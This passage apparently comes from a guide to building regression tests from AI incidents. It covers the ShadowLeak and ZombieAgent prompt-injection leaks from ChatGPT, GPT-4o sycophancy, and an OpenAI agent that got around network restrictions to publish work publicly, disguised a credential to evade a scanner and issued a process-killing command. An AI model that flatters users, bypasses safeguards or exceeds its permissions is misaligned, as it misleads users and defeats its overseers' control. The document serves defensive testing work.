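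### Replacing private data and confirming the failure again

Reports from bounty programmes should contain little customer data. Anthropic forbids researchers to keep data they come across, and 0DIN encourages them to use test accounts. But the failing run in an incident involved a real customer. The team has to remove the customer's details before saving the case, since a regression suite may last for years and many developers can usually read it.

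Blacking out the details is the quickest method but can ruin the test. If the order history contains only the word "REDACTED", the agent has nothing to leak, and a model that sees the word may become more cautious. It is better to replace each detail with an invented one of the same kind, such as a plausible name or an order number in the shop's usual format. The same invented value has to replace the original everywhere, including in the uploaded document, the test database and the check. Otherwise the agent may fail to find the order, or the check may search for an order number that no longer exists.

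The attacker's address also needs replacing, and more urgently, because a failing run will send data to it if the address is real and the test environment can send email. The shop should use an address on a domain it owns that looks like an ordinary outside domain. A model may recognise an obviously fake address as a placeholder, which could change the result.

After these edits, the team runs both documents on the unfixed version. Suppose it fails in 14 of 20 runs with the original document and 3 of 20 with the edited one. By Fisher's one-sided test, a drop this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the edits had no effect, so one of them has probably weakened the attack. The developers can restore the original details in groups, in a restricted environment, until the failure rate returns to its earlier level. They then look for a different invented value to replace the detail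 that mattered.

Small changes are harder to detect. With 20 runs each, a drop from 14 failing runs to 9 would happen by chance about 10% of the time. That uncertainty is usually acceptable for a regression case, since an edited document that fails in 9 of 20 runs is still a usable test. The team only has to record the new rate for later comparisons, and can then delete the unedited version unless the law or a continuing investigation requires the shop to keep it.

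Some material should never enter a test suite. Possessing sexual images of children, including images generated by a model, can be illegal even when they are kept as evidence. FLARE-AI therefore checks for such material in its first step and, if a report involves it, stops the normal report and directs the reporter to the authorities. Child-safety experts suggested that a separate report could record only which model was affected and that someone had flagged a risk. A developer's record of such a failure should be just as limited.

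### The completed record

For the support agent, the finished record could look like this, with invented dates and counts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and dates | Outside researcher, by email. Failure on 3 March, report on 4 March. A finding, not public. The security lead confirmed it on 5 March. |
| Permission | The researcher allows private testing and sharing with the model's provider, but not publication. |
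| Original input | Customer's question and eight-sentence document, with invented names and addresses |
| Reduced input | Same question, with sentences 3 and 6 only |
| Settings | Saved file with the model version, sampling settings, system instructions, tools, filters, clock and test account |
| Forbidden outcome | Order data goes to anyone except the customer |
| Check | Program that searches outgoing test mail, including copied recipients, for three invented order details (version 2) |
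| Unfixed version, 6 March | Original: 14 of 20 runs failed. Reduced: 13 of 20. Replay of the recorded leak: failed. |
| Fix | Permission check on the email tool, with a link to the code change |
| Fixed version, 9 March | Original: 0 of 59 runs failed. Reduced: 0 of 59. Replay: clean. |
| Blocked attempts, 9 March | The permission check stopped an email in 41 of 59 runs with the original and 38 of 59 with the reduced input. |
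| Benign twin | The agent sent the customer's confirmation in 50 of 50 runs. |
| Owner | Support-agent team |
| Later results | 2 June, new model version. Original: 0 of 59 runs failed, 4 blocked attempts. Reduced: 0 of 59, no blocked attempts. Replay: clean. |

The blocked attempts add information missing from the failure counts. In March the model tried to send the email about as often as before, and only the permission check prevented the leak. In June the new model tried much less often, and never with the reduced input, so the team should reduce the original input again.

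### What Giskard saves

Testing tools can store part of this record. Giskard's tutorial shows two formats: a suite that its automatic scan generates and a permanent test that a developer writes by hand.

The scan uses language models to write some of its attacks and takes others from fixed datasets. When a developer saves the resulting suite, the file contains each scenario's name and tags, the rules for the judging model, and a description of how to produce each input. For attacks from a dataset, the description includes the exact prompt. For many others, it refers only to a template from which a model writes a new attack at every replay, so the file doesn't contain the words that fooled the bot. A seed fixes which scenarios the scan selects, but not the wording of the attacks.

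Giskard points out that new wording helps because a fix that blocks only the old text won't pass for long. But a changed result could come from the bot, a weaker attack or the judge, so the saved suite can't replace a regression case and works better as a source of variants.

| Part of the record | Saved scan suite | Hand-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Exact for dataset prompts, often new at each replay for the rest | Exact |
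| Check | Written rules for a judging model | Two Python functions |
| Application under test | Chosen at replay | Named in the test, or chosen at replay |
| Original failing conversation | In the scan's results, which are separate from the suite | Not included |
| Permission, link to the fix, owner | Not recorded in the tutorial | Not recorded in the tutorial |

A team that uses such a scan should copy the failing conversation out of the results immediately, because the saved suite may not be able to recreate it. The team can keep the remaining fields in a separate file and put the case number in the test's name to link the test to that file. Giskard can also export test results in a standard format that most dashboards can read, which makes later results easy to collect.

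The hand-written test needs to be run on the weak bot before it can serve as a regression case. Its attack text was written for the test instead of copied from the scan, and the reported pass comes from the repaired bot. The weak bot fell for a similar injection during the scan, so it would probably fall for this one too, but the pass doesn't establish that. The test can take a different bot as its target, so a developer could find out by running it several times on the weak one.

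## Case reports of incidents and their fixes

Few teams publish records as complete as this one, but companies and outside researchers sometimes describe what went wrong in a real product and what its maker changed, often in a postmortem (a written account that follows a failure). Five such cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to examine whether the fix held. Most of the facts come from interested parties, either the product's maker or a company that sells security. None of the accounts includes the tests the maker added afterwards, so the regression case suggested for each is an inference.

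### Two leaks from ChatGPT

ChatGPT can read messages in a user's email account once it is connected. In June 2025 the security company Radware found that one planted email could make Deep Research, ChatGPT's agent for long research tasks, send personal details from the inbox to an outside server. The user only had to ask for a report on recent emails, and nothing on the screen showed the leak. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests, but not the number of tests.

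Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the finders, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September and reported a new attack with the same effect eight days later.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains why the leak was still possible. Earlier attacks had sent data out in altered web addresses, so OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. The new attack sent data out without altering any. OpenAI had also restricted the combined use of email connections and ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between chats. The restriction blocked using them in one order but not the other, so an attacker could make the leak repeat in later conversations.

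*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, an Ars Technica article from January 2026, describes a bypass that let Radware revive the ShadowLeak attack with only modest effort. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. There is little public evidence on whether the fix has held.

Radware sells protection for AI agents and advertises it beside both reports, so it benefits if the flaws look serious. The bypass is well supported, because the bounty platform that handled the report reproduced it before passing it to OpenAI. Radware's description of the first fix is less certain, because Radware could observe the change only from outside and OpenAI may have changed other things too.

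A regression case for ShadowLeak would use the planted email, a test inbox with an invented name and address, and a server that the testers control. It would have caught the original attack if it had started working again, but would have missed ZombieAgent, because the old email no longer worked and the new attack needed a different one. Only variants of the case that tried other ways of getting the same data out could have found ZombieAgent before Radware did.

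The team's wording of the forbidden outcome partly determines whether anyone writes such variants. ZombieAgent is a new problem if the team wrote that the agent must not put private data into a web address, but it is the same problem, and the August fix was incomplete, if the team wrote that inbox data must not reach a server the user did not choose. The second, broader wording is better here because the user loses the same data either way.

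It is safer for the check to flag every request to the planted server than to search outgoing requests for the invented name, because a search will miss data that the agent has encoded or split up. Some flagged requests will carry nothing private, but a team would want to know about those too. Radware saw several of them while developing the first attack. The benign twin could be an ordinary email with a link that the user asks the agent to open.

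Radware's early attempts would also make useful test cases. They were more direct, and the agent recognised them as malicious and refused them. A team that saved them, with a record that the guardrail had failed in none of the runs, could see whether a later update had weakened it.

Radware contrasts ShadowLeak with EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak sent data out when the user's screen displayed attacker-controlled content, such as an image. OpenAI already limited which sites could supply images to ChatGPT, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. A single test case for "data leaks" could therefore check image loading and miss the addresses that Deep Research opens.

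Narrow fixes are also common in conventional software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, counted 18 flaws in roughly the first half of 2022 that attackers were known to have exploited before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Maddie Stone, who published the count, argued that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of them.

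The count starts from flaws that attackers exploited and leaves out every patch that worked, so it doesn't mean that half of all patches are too narrow. Radware's two reports have the same limitation, as they describe one fix that an expert team set out to defeat.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model GPT-4o much more sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so this was an incident even without evidence of harm to a particular user.

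OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually open about the tests. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The automated evaluations and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* considers the release premature, given the company's earlier promises of rigorous measurement.

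The user trial may have had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, one of which trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial measured success partly by those same ratings. People often like to be agreed with, so a model that had learned to flatter them would tend to do well. OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals.

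By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of this kind block a release, even if they are hard to measure.

Restoring an old version removes a regression almost by definition, but there is little evidence on whether later models stayed free of it. In a later post, OpenAI reported substantial improvements in sycophancy with GPT-5, but the company was assessing its own model.

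A suitable regression case would contain conversations in which someone describes a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine on impulse, and asks for support. The test fails if the model endorses the plan, and a judging model would have to decide whether it did. In a matching benign case, the plan is sensible and the model should say so.

Some endorsements will occur in any version, so comparing the new model with the old one suits this case better than requiring zero endorsements. Some conversations should also include stored memories about the user, because OpenAI found that these sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

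A regression suite made only from past failures could not have caught the April update, because OpenAI had no earlier incident of that kind to build a test from. The only warning before the release was the testers' unease. A team can turn such unease into a test immediately by asking the testers which replies bothered them.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another corrupted the output, so a reply in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes made the system fail to consider the most probable next token.

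These were failures of quality rather than of guardrails, but the same faults could affect a model's refusals, which are also made of tokens. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

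Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other changes. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This is one of the few cases in which a company names a specific test it introduced. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them on the systems that serve customers. According to its status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported no continuing problems on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. None of these accounts describes a return of the same faults.

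The character test is a good regression case because a simple program can run it on any reply. The matching benign case would be a request for a Thai translation, where the characters belong.

The routing fault is harder to detect from replies. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour. At the lower rate, 100 independent test requests would have a 45% chance of all reaching the right servers. Real requests weren't independent, since later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server as the earlier ones. The routing records are much easier to check, because a program can compare each request with the type of server that handled it.

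For the compiler fault, a test could compare the production system's choice of token with a slower, exact calculation on saved inputs. Anthropic serves its models on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions that outside engineers noticed this difficulty. Passing a test on one kind is weak evidence about the others, so each of these tests has to run on all three.

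### A caching bug in Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic's evaluations again missed a problem that users had noticed. A caching change in Claude Code, meant to save money, introduced a bug that was one of the causes of the tool's decline in spring 2026. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it went on deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

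The bug was live from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

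In response, Anthropic will have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system instructions, and developers will keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. Anthropic will also gradually roll out changes that could make the model less capable.

Anthropic's stated remedy for the caching bug is better code review. It gave its automated reviewer the faulty change again, along with the other code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Testing a safeguard on a known mistake is sensible for the same reason that a team should see a regression case fail before relying on it. But Anthropic doesn't report how many times it tried each model or how often the reviewer flagged harmless changes.

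Anthropic considered all three causes resolved by 20 April. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted one who welcomed the postmortem but did not trust the company's assurance about the fixes.

The regression test for this bug starts a session, moves a simulated clock forward by more than an hour, and continues for three turns. On the third turn, it checks that the request to the model still contains the reasoning from the first two turns after the break. The test needs only one run and no real model, because the bug was in what the software sent, not in Claude's replies. It has to run on the version that customers use, without the internal experiments.

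The shop could use a similar test for its support agent. If a customer says early in a conversation that nobody else may see the order history, the test can check that the model's input still includes that message after a long pause.

### An agent that published its own work

The most informative case about tests is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes what happened when staff began internal, monitored use of a model that OpenAI had built to work on its own for very long periods.

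In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions that kept it off the internet, then followed the contest's instructions and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

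In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It wrote openly in its comments and reasoning that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to stopping the model.

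OpenAI paused access to the model and made changes before allowing limited use again. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain instructions for longer, since it had tended to lose them in long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around them.

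This is close to recommended regression testing practice, but OpenAI doesn't state how many situations it replayed, how often it ran each one or what share of actions the monitor caught. It acknowledges that a replayed run may take a different course because of chance and imperfect reconstruction, so a clean replay could mean that the model never tried the unwanted action. Counting attempts separately from interventions would show whether it did.

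One of the missed actions also makes the severity rating look too lenient. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In a regression case, the team should count the attempt itself as the forbidden outcome, because the command could have finished on a slightly faster machine.

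OpenAI also writes that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the closest any of the five cases comes to evidence that tests made from incidents are useful. The claim is hard to weigh because OpenAI gives no figures and the monitor and the extra training were introduced at about the same time. Good results on the evaluations would also be weaker evidence if OpenAI trained the model on similar situations.

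The Foretellix CTO Blog's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) criticises the case from the viewpoint of an engineer who tested computer chips and self-driving cars for decades. OpenAI's rules already covered the conflict between Slack and GitHub by ranking an explicit instruction from the person in charge above one found in the task's materials. In OpenAI's public tests of those rules, the engineer found 47 prompts for the general principle about whose instructions come first. He or she found none for the clause on authority a user delegates implicitly, which decides this case, or for the two clauses about asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI also measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, so the real gap may be smaller.

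The blog's other objection is that replays stay close to past incidents. It recommends listing the features that could matter and testing random combinations of them. Here, the features include where an instruction comes from, whether the action can be undone, and how late in the run the conflict appears. Three sources, two kinds of action and three stages give 18 combinations, and the GitHub incident covers only one. The team would report results for each combination and keep some scenarios out of training. The engineer helped invent this style of testing and naturally favours it, but the argument is consistent with the experiments on hidden variants.

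A regression test for the GitHub incident would recreate the conflict on a test copy of the site. The user asks the agent to keep the results inside the company, but the task's materials ask for a public submission. The agent fails if it tries to publish, which a program can detect in the network records. In the matching benign case, the user allows publication and the agent should go ahead.

Running this case live is slow. If each run lasts an hour, 59 runs take 59 hours of agent time, although a team can run many at once. Starting each run from a recording made shortly before the model looked for a way out would save most of that time. The weakness in the restrictions needs a separate test in ordinary code that tries the same route directly and doesn't depend on whether the model keeps trying.

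### How cases reach the public

The table separates what the owners state about new tests from the public evidence on whether each fix held.

| Case | Who noticed the failure | New tests, according to the owner | Evidence that the fix held |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Outside researchers | None mentioned in Radware's account | It did not: ZombieAgent had the same effect |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, from use after release | Sycophancy tests promised | OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 |
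| Faults in serving Claude | Users | Character test added, others promised | No return described |
| Claude Code caching bug | Users | Broader evaluations, but none named for this bug | Anthropic's statement |
| Long-running model | OpenAI, while monitoring internal use | Evaluations made from the incidents | OpenAI's statement, covering several weeks |

No pre-release test caught any of the five, but this reflects which cases become public. A failure caught before release is normally recorded only in an internal log. The same is true when a regression test stops an old vulnerability from coming back, because customers never see a problem and nobody has a reason to write about it.

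Companies also choose which failures to explain. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Smaller failures would be less likely to get such an account. Security companies have a different reason to publish, since only a successful bypass is good advertising.

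*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds that current legal rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent experts investigate them. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent external investigation.

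Selection of this kind can badly distort how often fixes appear to fail. Suppose companies make 100 fixes and 90 of them hold. If 5 of the 10 bad fixes become public but only 5 of the 90 good ones do, half of the published fixes will have been too weak, although the true share is one in ten. ZombieAgent shows that a real fix can be too narrow, and the GPT-4o update shows that a large set of tests can have an important gap. Even a hundred more cases like these would not show what share of fixes hold or how many failures regression cases have prevented.

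A team can collect part of that missing information itself. Each time a saved case blocks a release, the team can record whether the investigation found a returning failure, a new one or a mistake in the test. After a year, it might find that its cases had blocked nine releases, four of them because an old vulnerability had come back. To learn how many of those four another control would have stopped, the team would also need to run the blocked versions in a test environment with the remaining guardrails switched on.
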